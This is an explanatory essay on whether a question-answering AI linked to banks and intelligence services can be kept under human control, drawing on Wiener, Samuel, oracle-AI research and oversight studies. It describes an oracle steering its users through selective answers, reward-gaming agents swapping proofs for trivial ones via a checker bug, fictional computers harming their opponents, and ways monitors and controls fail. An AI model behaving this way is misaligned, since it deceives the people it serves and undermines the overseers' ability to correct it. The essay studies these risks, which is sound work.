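# Can a Computer That Only Answers Questions Be Kept Under Human Control Once Banks and Intelligence Services Are Connected to It?

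## The system, its connections and what control over it means

A question-answering system is a computer system whose only output is answers to questions, given in plain text or as a number. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) mentions that such a system could help a trader predict stock prices, a doctor make a diagnosis or a politician choose a climate policy. Software that calculates the probability of a mortgage default is an existing example.

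The system considered here is a very large one of this kind, running in one place and serving many institutions. Banks send it payment records, intelligence services send it reports, and both consult it. It only reasons and replies, and it holds no money and gives no orders. Whether people would keep control of such a machine is an old question. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel argued over a version of it in 1960, long before anyone could build such a machine.

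Researchers call the very capable version an oracle. *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), which Bostrom wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, examines the idea at length and describes an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) summarises their oracle as a system at least as intelligent as a person that runs on a single physical machine, can be reset by its operators and draws background information from a read-only module. A system that serves banks and intelligence services fits this description only in part. It can also have read-only access, but its data comes from dozens of outside institutions, and a reset would interrupt all of them at once. Problems of control can also arise before such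 a system is as intelligent as a person.

### What "connected" means

Saying that a bank is connected to such a system may mean any of three things. Read access is permission to receive an institution's data, such as a bank's payment records, without sending anything back into its ledgers. The answer channel carries the system's replies to whoever asked. Write access is permission to change an institution's records or trigger its operations, such as by blocking a transfer or adding a name to a watch list. A system that "only thinks" has read access and an answer channel but no write access.

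Read access can be wide or narrow. The United States already runs a narrow link between bank data and intelligence work, the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. It searches data from Swift, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. The US Treasury's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Questions and Answers* describes a computer network with no connection to any other data system. Analysts may search only for counter-terrorism purposes, must already have information linking the subject of the search to terrorism, and leave a detailed log of each search. The programme excludes data mining and automated profiling. Under those rules, nobody could ask the system which bank is most likely to fail, because the question has nothing to do with terrorism and answering it requires searching everyone's payments. The central system would need much wider read access.

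Armstrong and O'Rorke point out in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) that even if an oracle is perfectly confined, it still affects the world through its answers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains that an answer changes the state of the world because people read it.

Much then depends on who or what asks the questions and receives the answers. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the user of an AI agent as whoever issues the initial request, and allows that this may be another AI. Suppose that a bank's payment software, rather than a person, asks the central system every morning how risky each bank is and blocks transfers to any bank whose risk is above a threshold. The system's answers can then stop payments even though it formally has no write access anywhere.

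### One question, four arrangements

For example, the system might receive payment data from one country's banks and reports from its intelligence service. An official at the financial supervisor asks which bank is most likely to fail this month, and the system names a mid-sized bank. The payments show large depositors leaving, and an intelligence report suggests that a foreign government is behind the withdrawals. Neither the banks nor the intelligence service could have connected these facts alone. This is the reason for sharing a system, but it also means that hardly anyone outside the system can check the answer.

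In the mildest arrangement, an analyst reads the computer's reply, compares it with the bank's accounts, calls a colleague, and then either writes a note or does nothing.

The supervisor may want more than a name, so the system drafts a recommendation to freeze transfers out of the bank, which an official must sign before anything happens. The system then answers a different kind of question. LessWrong distinguishes a predictor, which outputs probabilities, from an advisor, which answers what people ought to do. A forecast that the bank will fail turns out right or wrong, but to recommend a freeze, the system also needs some basis for ranking the depositors who want their money against the other people a collapse would hurt.

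The supervisor could also let the freeze take effect after thirty minutes unless the official vetoes it, or let it take effect immediately, in which case the official finds out afterwards.

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation that ranks arrangements like these. Shneiderman (2020) reprints it in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* to criticise it. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5 it executes its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto, at level 7 it executes and then informs the human, and at level 10 it ignores the human entirely. The four versions of the bank question correspond, in order, to levels 4 to 7, except that the analyst's forecast does not yet suggest any action.

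The system gives supervised advice if a person must sign off on each recommendation before it takes effect. If its output takes effect unless a person vetoes it, the system is acting autonomously. Suppose it recommends freezing a bank's transfers while the responsible official is stuck in a lift with no phone signal. If the official's signature is required, transfers continue. If the official has only a veto, the freeze takes effect without anyone having chosen it in this case, and the bank's customers cannot move their money.

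A veto is still a human safeguard. An alert official with good information and thirty minutes to decide whether to use it may well have more control over events than a tired one who signs forty recommendations a day. So whether a system advises or acts does not determine whether people control it, although the two questions are often confused.

Crossing the line can also take very little technical work. If a clerk types in the freeze after the official signs, the system has no write access. If the official's click itself sends the command, the connection already exists, and a change of settings is enough to let the system act unless the official objects. Feng and colleagues define agency as the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which grows with the tools a system has. They define autonomy as the extent to which a system's designers let it run without the user's involvement. A program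 that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background and nobody watches.

Courts may put the boundary somewhere else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, automatically calculates scores and passes them to lenders, who formally decide whether to lend. The European Union's highest court held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing the score already counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, this conclusion stems from the German court's description of lenders almost always refusing when the score was too low. By that reasoning, an official who signs nearly every freeze the system recommends is no longer deciding, even if the formal procedure leaves the decision to the official. The ruling concerns decisions about individuals,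 so it would not cover a freeze on a bank, but its test of how people use the answer in practice seems right for that case too.

Shneiderman objects to the ten-level scale itself, because a single line from human control to full automation implies that more automation always means less control. He disagrees, and cites surgical robots, which let surgeons make more precise incisions in organs that are hard to reach. He also cites high-frequency trading algorithms, which have caused flash crashes that cost billions of dollars within minutes, though market managers can often repair the damage if they have adequate logs of the trades. If he is right, an automatic freeze that the supervisor can see, explain and undo within the hour might leave people with more control than a signed order that none of them understood.

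### Knowing, judging and stopping

Whatever the arrangement, control therefore means that the overseers can know what the system is doing, judge it in time, and correct or stop it. They need all three abilities. Overseers lack control if they understand a mistake but cannot reverse it, or if they have a working switch but do not know when to use it.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) derive a similar list from theories of moral responsibility. They say an effective overseer has causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Someone who can only observe, or whose stop button does not work, is therefore not an effective overseer. Self-control is a practical requirement. If the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, the overseer is in charge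 only formally.

In the case of the freeze, knowing means seeing that the answer relied on one intelligence report and having some idea how reliable that report is. The official at the supervisor may not have clearance to read it. Judging in time means reaching a view before the thirty minutes run out, or before the day's payments go through. Correcting means lifting the freeze and completing the payments it held up. If the fault is in the system rather than in that one answer, somebody must also be able to change the system or switch it off.

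Gaube, Langer and colleagues define human oversight similarly in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), as monitoring a system and intervening when there is reason to. They also warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility but lack the means to prevent harm. The official who signs without being able to read the intelligence report is in this position. Her signature makes the arrangement look supervised, which gives everyone else a reason to be less vigilant.

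The three conditions leave out fitting intentions, which Sterz and colleagues include in their list, because an operator can have full control without them. He may understand the machine perfectly, react in time and be able to switch it off at will, and still use it to ruin a rival bank. Everyone else has then lost control of it, so it makes little sense to ask whether "humans" control the system without asking which ones.

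At least three groups can claim some control over the machine. The operator, meaning the company or agency that runs it, can read its logs, retrain it and turn it off. A client institution, such as a bank or an intelligence service, can disregard an answer or stop sending data, but it will usually know little about what other clients have sent. The public acts through legislators, courts, regulators and inspectors, often after the event. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight that correspond roughly to these groups. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm, and a client's own staff are well placed to do this. Systemic oversight examines performance over many cases and leads to retraining or redesign, which requires an operator's access. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. This is closest to the public's role, although the compliance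 officer in their example works inside a hospital.

Public control can extend to individual questions. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, reported that the agreement between the EU and the United States on Swift data placed use of the data under a group of independent inspectors. The European Commission would appoint one of them, who could demand a justification before any use of the data and block searches that seemed illegitimate. Someone who neither runs nor uses the system can therefore know about a search and judge it in time to stop it. This presumably works only while there are few enough searches for a person to review.

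Today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, can be advisers or agents. A model that takes in text and returns text is a question-answering system. The same model becomes an agent, a system that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, when it is given tools to browse the web, run programs or send payments. How far people stay involved is a separate choice. Feng and colleagues describe five versions of an agent with the same model, tools, computer and request, in which the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or just an observer. An operator plans the work while the agent suggests search queries, whereas a consultant leaves the planning to the agent and gives feedback when it asks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), counts even a language model that only answers questions as an agent, whose actions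 consist of text. This is broader than the usual meaning of the word, but it is a fair warning against assuming that a system is under control because it only answers questions.

### Four positions

Wiener argued that people can lose control of a machine that only gives advice, because it can work faster than they can judge what it produces. Samuel replied that a machine has no will of its own and so remains a tool of the people who program and use it. Some AI safety researchers accept that an oracle might steer the people who question it, and they propose building one whose goals do not depend on the effects of its answers. Others see the danger in the people who own or consult the machine, who may have full control of it and use it against everyone else.

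## The case that advice alone can defeat control

In May 1960, *Science* published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a version of a lecture Norbert Wiener had given in Chicago the previous December. Wiener (1960) argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations, which may make them both effective and dangerous. He was rejecting a belief he thought common among the public, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People who believe this tend to conclude that a machine must always stay open to human correction.

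Most of the machines in his article act on the world directly. His argument needs some adapting to cover a computer that only answers questions, and some parts of it apply better than others.

### Surprise, delay and missing information

Wiener took his first evidence from checkers (draughts). A simple program scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained or lost and how freely the pieces can move, and plays the move with the highest score. The weights never change, so an opponent who finds a trick that beats the program can use it again. A learning program also keeps a record of past games. From time to time it stops playing, works out which weights best match won games rather than lost or drawn ones, and resumes with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could clearly outplay their programmers. The programmer still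 chose the factors, but he no longer decided how much each one counted, and the program's tactics could surprise him. Wiener concluded that the makers of these machines no longer had completely effective control over them.

This is a modest claim, since a man who loses at checkers to his own program can stop playing. But he can no longer predict the program's moves, and that matters more when the stakes are higher. Genewein and colleagues recall a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert commentators and turned out to be highly effective. Such surprises make it hard to decide whether to follow a machine's advice, because a brilliant suggestion can look much like a blunder at the time.

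Wiener allowed that people may be able to understand any machine they build sooner or later, but he thought "later" could easily be too late. By the time a driver sees a wall and brakes, the car may already have hit it. In the same way, people may work out what a machine was doing only long after it has finished, when criticism can't prevent anything. Wiener said that for this to happen, the machine only needs to be faster than people, not more intelligent. The difference in speed is now very large. Genewein and colleagues note that current language models can take in several books in seconds.

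Wiener argued that being able to switch a machine off is not enough if its overseer doesn't know when to do it. He compared such an overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have perfectly good muscles and motor nerves but, like a paralysed patient, cannot stand, because he can no longer sense what position his body is in. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. The owner could stop the factory at any time, but he might go bankrupt from his stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

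### Winning on points

Wiener expected that learning machines might one day decide when to launch weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity first. Its makers would have to train it on a war game instead, with rules for who wins. Wiener warned that if those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may well find a policy that wins on points and sacrifices everything else, including national survival.

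A financial supervisor would face a milder version of this problem. Severe banking crises are rare, and nobody would start one to train a computer, so the designers would probably use simulated crises and score the system's recommendations by how few banks fail. The system might then learn to recommend freezing transfers out of any bank at the first sign of trouble, because this saves nearly every bank in a simulation that leaves out whether people can pay their rent. In a real country, the freezes would keep people from paying their rent, and customers of healthy banks would rush to withdraw their money before the next freeze.

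Something similar happened in an experiment with mathematical proofs, which are also only text. Genewein and colleagues describe how Paglieri and colleagues (2026) asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference, where an automatic checker marked the work. When the problems became difficult, one agent discovered that a bug let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Several agents pointed out the cheating, tried to warn the conference organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues thought the protesters could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in the experimenters.

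The experiment used agents working together, so it does not show how a single question-answering system would behave. But the fault was in the checker, and a faulty checker can just as easily give a question-answering system good scores and mislead its designers into connecting it to the banks.

### The clever slave

Wiener's comparison with slavery is the one closest to a machine that only advises. A slave owner wants his slave to be intelligent, and therefore useful, but also obedient. Wiener thought complete intelligence and complete obedience were incompatible. He supposed that many clever Greek slaves in ancient Rome must have directed their less intelligent masters instead of obeying them.

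The master formally remains in charge and gives the orders, but he chooses among options that the slave has described to him. The official at the supervisor could end up in the same situation. She asks what can be done about the failing bank, and the system offers a freeze or a forced sale. She is free to choose either. A loan to get the bank through the month might have been better, but the system did not mention it and she did not think of it.

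Wiener gave no example of a Roman and his slave, so this step rests on an analogy. The analogy also has a gap, because a slave has his own interests and a reason to pursue them secretly. Arthur Samuel targeted this gap when he replied that a machine has no will. But a system without a will could still leave out the loan, and this one may have done so because few cases in its training data involved one. Either way, the official has fewer options than she realises, although only a machine with aims would limit them for its own benefit.

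### From machines that act to machines that answer

A defender of advisory systems can accept nearly all of this and say that Wiener has explained why the central system should only give advice. His war machine launches the weapons itself, and his factory makes the bottles itself. He was most worried about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody has the information to intervene in time. An answer has no effect until somebody reads it. If the official wants to think for two days, the freeze is delayed by two days, however fast the computer is.

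This is a good reply if she can wait. In a bank run, however, her deadline depends on how fast depositors withdraw their money. If the money will be gone by four o'clock, an analysis she finishes at six is the late criticism Wiener described, even though the computer has not touched any payments. The same thing happens without a crisis if the system produces four hundred answers a day and she has time to examine ten.

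Advice can also do damage slowly, as the bottle factory did. Suppose the system rates small regional banks as slightly riskier than they are. Other banks charge them a little more to borrow, and after a few years some of them close. Each rating looks reasonable to the person who checks it. To notice the mistake, somebody would have to compare hundreds of ratings across many institutions, but each client normally sees only its own.

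Isaac Asimov had already written stories about people who live under this kind of advice. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four supercomputers manage the world economy by giving instructions that people carry out. The computers start making small errors that harm people who oppose them. The errors turn out to be deliberate. The computers have concluded that humanity needs their guidance, so they are quietly sidelining their opponents.

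"All the Troubles of the World" (1958) is closer to the system considered here. A computer called Multivac holds data on every citizen and tells the authorities which crimes are likely to happen. It warns of a murder, and the police arrest a man, but the predicted probability goes up. The man's son asks Multivac how to free his father and receives detailed instructions. Following them to the end would have disabled Multivac, which is tired of humanity's problems and wants to die. Multivac cannot lie, and its forecast to the authorities is accurate, but neither the officials nor the boy knows what it told the other. Banks and intelligence services that each see only their own answers would have the same difficulty.

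Asimov's stories illustrate how a computer can steer people without giving a false answer. They are no evidence about how likely any of this is, because he gave both machines wishes of their own.

### Answering as a form of acting

Researchers since Asimov have developed the idea outside fiction. *Thinking inside the box* assumes there is no strong reason to expect artificial intelligence to stop at the human level. A much more capable system with flawed goals would have great power over the future, and the paper examines whether restricting it to answering questions would solve the problem. It concludes that such an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

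Part of the danger lies with the people who use an oracle. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, warns that people remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering, which means getting people to do something by exploiting their trust or fears. He adds that they may also become dependent on the oracle. To manipulate its operators, an oracle needs a purpose that manipulation serves and a good understanding of them, but they can become dependent on it even if it has neither. If the supervisor's analysts stop reading bank accounts because the system does it better, in ten years nobody may be left who can tell when it is wrong.

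Chapter 10 of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses oracles. According to *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom allows that an oracle might be a mere tool or a rational agent that can act only by answering questions. He counts a pocket calculator as a narrow superintelligent oracle. A calculator is far better at arithmetic than any person, yet nobody has ever lost control of anything to one, so superhuman ability alone is not enough to make an oracle dangerous.

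Unlike a calculator, though, a general oracle would have some understanding of the person using it. Bostrom calls answering any question in ordinary language "AI-complete", a term for problems as hard as building general human-level intelligence. He thinks anyone who managed it could probably also build an AI with a decent understanding of human intentions. The central system needs some understanding of how people behave to be useful at all. It can't forecast a bank run without some model of frightened depositors, and the same knowledge would help it predict how an official will react to a warning.

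A system that only looks for good answers might still behave like an agent. In *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, a later discussion by the reading group, a participant takes Bostrom to be arguing that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal. A program that searches millions of possible plans for the one with the highest score may find a ruthless plan, even though the program has no desires. The discussion also includes the opposite intuition, that tools are safer because they are much more transparent. Its example is a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions, in which nobody expects an agent to appear mid-calculation.

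The solver seems to represent simple tools fairly but the central system poorly. It searches only over the variables its user has written down. If those are trucks and delivery times, its search will not produce a way to influence the dispatcher. A system that reasons in ordinary language about banks, ministers and depositors is not limited to a short list of variables. Bostrom suggests that an explicitly agent-like structure can make a very capable system more predictable and transparent, and he does not assume that a tool is easier to oversee.

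Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, raises a more basic difficulty in *Dreams of Friendliness*. He asks whether an oracle considers the consequences of its answers, and whether it cares about them as its users do. If it doesn't, it may give its users a disastrous plan without warning them. If it does, it has preferences about what happens in the world and can act on them through its choice of answers. Operators who want warnings may therefore have to give the system some of the concern for outcomes that they hoped to leave out.

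Genewein and colleagues state the modern version of this argument most directly. They count an oracle as an agent that acts through text, though they acknowledge that text gives it less control over events than other kinds of action would. But the world their oracle interacts with does not reset after each question, so its answers can affect the data and questions it receives later. Suppose the oracle's only goal is to minimize its future prediction errors. It can do that by understanding the world better, but Genewein and colleagues point out that it could also make the world easier to predict or get its users to ask questions with more predictable answers.

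In the bank case, the system might forecast how much money each bank will hold at the end of the week. Deposits in a frozen bank hardly move, so forecasts about it are nearly always right. Alarming answers lead officials to freeze more banks. If the designers keep retraining the system on its own forecasting record, they may unintentionally reward alarming answers, because accurate forecasts tend to follow them. This resembles the checkers program adjusting its weights after a series of wins. It could happen even if the system does not understand what it is doing. The designers could avoid much of this effect by scoring the system only on past events that its answers could not have influenced.

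Whether answering is a form of acting depends on what counts as an action. A telephone directory has effects, since people ring the numbers in it, but it is not an agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes the step from predicting an answer to selecting an intervention as the most important conceptual move in the field. The distinction matters here because every answer that somebody reads has some effect, which alone is no reason for alarm. The worrying case is a system that selects answers because of what the reader will do next. To show that an oracle is dangerous in this way, one has to show that its training or its goals favour answers for their effects.

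Reading the replies may not be enough to keep the computer under control. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) points out that an ordinary oracle and an agentic one both return a response to whoever asked. Even without access to the outside world, an agentic oracle may have broken the question into parts, made further queries of its own and revised its plan several times before replying. If it has read access to bank data and decides to request extra records from one bank, the request may reveal to that bank's staff that they are under suspicion, hours before the supervisor receives an answer.

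### How much the machine has to be capable of

Much of the case applies even to a system that is no cleverer than a good analyst and has no aims, provided it is fast and hard to follow. Officials can still learn of a mistake too late, or have an off switch without knowing when to use it, and designers can still reward the wrong thing. This is the strongest part of Wiener's argument, because banks and governments could run into these problems with software they already have.

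It is also the part with the most ordinary remedies. The supervisor can ask for fewer answers, arrange for freezes that are easy to reverse, and have a second team look for patterns across many recommendations. Speed and opacity don't matter much when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as the location of a missing payment. Wiener showed that a working switch does not guarantee control, but he did not show that people must lose control of every fast machine. A supervisor that is willing to wait for an explanation, and to accept some losses in the meantime, can keep a good deal of control.

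The retraining problem requires one further assumption, that the system's answers influence the results its designers later use to score it. It does not require superhuman ability, since even a fairly crude system could drift towards alarming forecasts if such forecasts happened to improve its record, much as the checkers program came to favour whatever had won.

Deliberate steering requires far more. The system would need an aim that extends beyond the current answer and a way to pursue it across answers. It would also have to predict its readers well enough to influence them without being caught. That might take little ability if the readers are careless, but it would probably take more than any human adviser has if several institutions compare their answers and check them against independent evidence. Experiments on persuasion could help show how much more. The clever slave, Asimov's computers,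 and Armstrong's warnings about traps and social engineering all concern deliberate steering. If Samuel is right that machines have no will, this part of the case fails, but the rest is largely unaffected.

Armstrong still considers oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs. This is plausible when comparing the same system with and without the ability to act, since an AI that can send payments can also send misleading messages. But people may give an oracle more access. An intelligence service that would refuse to let an autonomous agent near its files might give an oracle all of them, reasoning that it only answers questions.

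## The case that a machine without a will remains an instrument

Arthur Samuel published his refutation of Wiener in *Science* in September 1960, four months after Wiener's article. Wiener had started from checkers programs that learn, and Samuel had written one. The IEEE Computer Society's short biography, *Arthur Lee Samuel*, names it as his best-known work. By 1964 the program beat him consistently, and he still saw no reason to fear it.

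### Borrowed intentions

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints a passage in which Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people have put into it comes out. Samuel knew that Wiener had set out to reject this belief. His sentence included the words "Wiener to the contrary", according to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*.

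Samuel argued that when machines seem to want things, the intentions are either the programmer's, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's own by rules he has laid down. Suppose the central system is forecasting bank failures and requests more payment records from one bank, as if curious. On Samuel's account, the request comes from people who wanted accurate forecasts and wrote rules for deciding which records would help.

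He added that a machine can do none of this until someone has told it how to proceed. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he argued, must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel seems to have expected his readers to refuse both options. But Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two leading AI researchers of the time, accepted the second. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for the business magazine *Fortune*, reports their view that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer, since genes program him at birth and experience programs him afterward. If Newell and Simon are right, a machine could have a will in whatever sense people have one.

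Goals can also be explained without a will. The psychologist Steven Pinker credits Wiener with explaining purposes and goals in terms of feedback and control. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) gives the example of a torpedo that follows its target, which Wiener's theory treats as essentially no different from a person moving intentionally. The torpedo has a goal in this sense without wanting anything. The goal also comes from people, as Samuel said, because the navy chose the target. But if the steering jams and the torpedo circles back, it endangers the crew that fired it. Samuel's argument may help them decide whom to blame, but it does little to help them regain control of the torpedo.

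### How people took the dispute

Newspapers took Wiener's warnings seriously. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a clipping headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil". Pessimists Archive describes coverage that presented him as a better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who predicted that machines would come to rule over people. But Time magazine reported that many of Wiener's colleagues admitted he was a great mathematician but accused him of sensationalism. Samuel kept to his view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for a social science journal, Samuel (1962) called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

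The magazine that printed *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with Wiener, also quoted the computer scientist Robert Fano, who put the same idea more simply by comparing the computer to a knife. A knife can be a tool for eating or a weapon, and nobody would think of banning knives. The comparison is fair as a point about blame, but a computer, unlike a knife, may give its owner four hundred recommendations a day.

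Burck never mentions Wiener, but he examines a similar fear, that people may stop making important decisions themselves because computers produce such neat ones. He draws mainly on David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who had written in *Science* about the misuse of computers and described two problems that can arise even if the machine has no will. In their first example, a computer plots the route of a new highway from physical factors alone, so nobody considers whether the road will be ugly. They also worried that military computers would react too quickly for the people who nominally make the judgments.

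Burck replied that only fools would ignore these warnings, but that they were one-sided and based on supposition rather than experience. He took their existence as a sign that others would listen. He also trusted competition, arguing that a company that left its judgment to a machine would be vulnerable to smarter rivals.

This works well for a bank that buys its own computer. If the bank relies on bad forecasts, a competitor with better judgment can take its customers. But if every bank consults the same central system, they all make the same mistake at the same time, and no bank gains an advantage by noticing it. An intelligence service has no customers to lose, so it doesn't face this pressure at all.

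The psychologist Ulric Neisser, whom Burck also quotes, saw the missing will as a reason to keep computers away from certain decisions. If machines thought as people do, he said, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. But computers are "shallowly motivated". This does no harm in technical work, where it is fairly simple to say what counts as a solution, but it matters a great deal in military, moral and government decisions. People expect a human decision maker to do the right thing even in circumstances nobody foresaw. An official at the financial supervisor, for example, knows without being told that depositors have rent to pay. A computer can deal only with circumstances its programmer anticipated.

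Samuel was no less critical of Wiener in 1981, when the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on one of Wiener's older papers. In drafts of his reply, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified".

In the older paper, from about 1952, Wiener himself had said that the danger in machines came from human stupidity and not from any independent will. In the drafts, Samuel attributed this calm view to Wiener's belief that computers would always be far less complex than brains. By 1981 new chips had closed much of that gap, and Samuel admitted that they would have made Wiener worry even more. He insisted that Wiener's earlier conclusion was still valid, but he gave no new reason in the drafts to replace the weakened one. Presumably he relied on his 1960 argument that even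 a very complex machine follows instructions.

### Showing the options without carrying them out

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, revived the position in 2012 without referring to a machine's will. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of an organisation that warned about AI, he divided software into tools and agents. Both first calculate which action would score best on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user the result in a readable form, with the likely consequences and other actions that scored well.

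Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Nothing in the program is trying to get him to take that route, so it has no reason to trick him. Karnofsky thought all the software he knew of worked in roughly this way, and he saw no reason why a vastly more capable program could not. He objected that Yudkowsky's argument in *Dreams of Friendliness* against question-answering machines did not deal with software like this.

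Such a tool would have helped the official whose system offered her a freeze or a forced sale but left out the loan. It would have listed all three options with their scores, so she would not have had to think of the loan herself. This is a good answer to Wiener's point about the clever slave, provided that the tool has evaluated the loan.

It also depends on the list being an accurate record of the calculation. Engineers wrote the scoring rules for a route planner, so they can look up why it ranked one road above another. A large language model has no such rules. It produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, and the explanation may omit whatever led to the recommendation. Karnofsky's second step, summarising the calculation for the user, is therefore much harder for the central system than for a route planner. Some critics also doubt that people would leave a useful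 tool unable to act.

### Many bounded jobs

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, expected advanced AI to resemble an industry made up of many separate services. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people wrongly picture it as a single mind. Each service would do a particular job, including developing new services, and would deliver a definite result with limited time and resources. A translation service could be far better than any human translator and still have no plans beyond finishing the translation.

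Drexler argued that people could make rapid progress in AI without building an agent that rewrites itself. AI research also consists of tasks, such as designing a network or testing a result, and he thought people could automate these one by one. He was responding to the many people who worry about an agent that improves itself until nobody can stop it. He accepted that somebody could still build a dangerous agent, and that good AI services might make this easier, but he claimed that people would not need one to get the benefits of AI.

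Drexler applied this to question-answering systems too. If several of them check one another's work, they will probably expose a deceptive answer unless they collude. He thought people could easily prevent collusion by giving the systems different training, knowledge and tasks, and no shared memory.

This plan would divide the central system into largely separate services. One would look for unusual withdrawals, another would assess the intelligence report, and another would list the supervisor's options. Each would keep nothing after finishing its job. But the banks were connected to the intelligence service so that somebody could consider the withdrawals and the report together, and some service would still need access to both. That service would be much narrower than a general adviser, and the supervisor could compare its answer with that of a second service trained differently. If the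 two agreed, she would still find it hard to check their answer.

### Ordinary engineering

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest recent case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people can and should control AI as they control other technologies. They still consider it important, and compare it to electricity and the internet.

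Narayanan and Kapoor separate intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. A very capable system has little power if nobody gives it access to anything, so they concentrate on limiting what a system can do. They list many methods that engineers already use, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a process when something looks wrong, and the principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the permissions it needs for its task. These methods do not require a person to approve every output, and they can limit the damage even if the model has learned bad behavior. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work.

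For the central system, this might mean letting it read payment totals but not customers' names, and limiting how many banks it can freeze in a day. The limit should be enforced by separate software that the system cannot alter. Samuel would probably have approved, because such a limit depends on people knowing what they want to prevent and very little on how the machine reasons.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect that people will take this trouble. They argue that badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying, and that institutions are slow to adopt new technology where errors have serious consequences. One of their cautionary examples is a program from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in a hospital it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed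 doctors with false alarms.

The example supports their point that success in tests is a poor guide to success in use. It gives less reason to expect caution, because many hospitals were already using the program when outside researchers measured how badly it did. Hospitals could at least compare its warnings with the patients who developed sepsis. A financial supervisor would have far fewer bank failures to compare with its forecasts, and each freeze would make it harder to know what would have happened without it.

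### Behaviour that nobody specified

The main objection to this argument begins with Samuel's own program. Burck explains that a game of checkers allows about 10<sup>40</sup> choices, far too many to search, so the program used rules of thumb to pick the moves worth examining. It learned from its past games until it played better than Samuel.

Samuel denied that this made the computer superior in general. He said it used no information or technique that a person could not know. Its advantages were perfect memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a man years. This may well be true, but it supports Wiener's argument. If checking a move takes years, nobody can check it before the next move, even if they could understand every step.

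Samuel was also confident because he thought that instructing a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine ends up with. As machines improved, their makers would therefore have to understand more and more, and would remain in charge. He told *Fortune* that machines would one day modify their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how.

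Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception. People might build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. He guessed that this was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck adds that the parts would cost more than a quintillion dollars, although his figures for cells, connections and prices come to about a trillion at most. He also describes the Perceptron, a device by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt whose connections grew stronger after successful responses. It could learn to recognise letters better without anyone adjusting each connection by hand. Samuel expected that people would get much further in this direction only by understanding thought better, and that their control would grow with their understanding.

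Today's language models come from that line of research. Samuel was right about copying a brain, which nobody has done. But engineers have made such networks much more capable by adding data and computing power, without understanding how a network arrives at a given answer. Samuel had assumed that they would have to understand the networks better to make them more capable.

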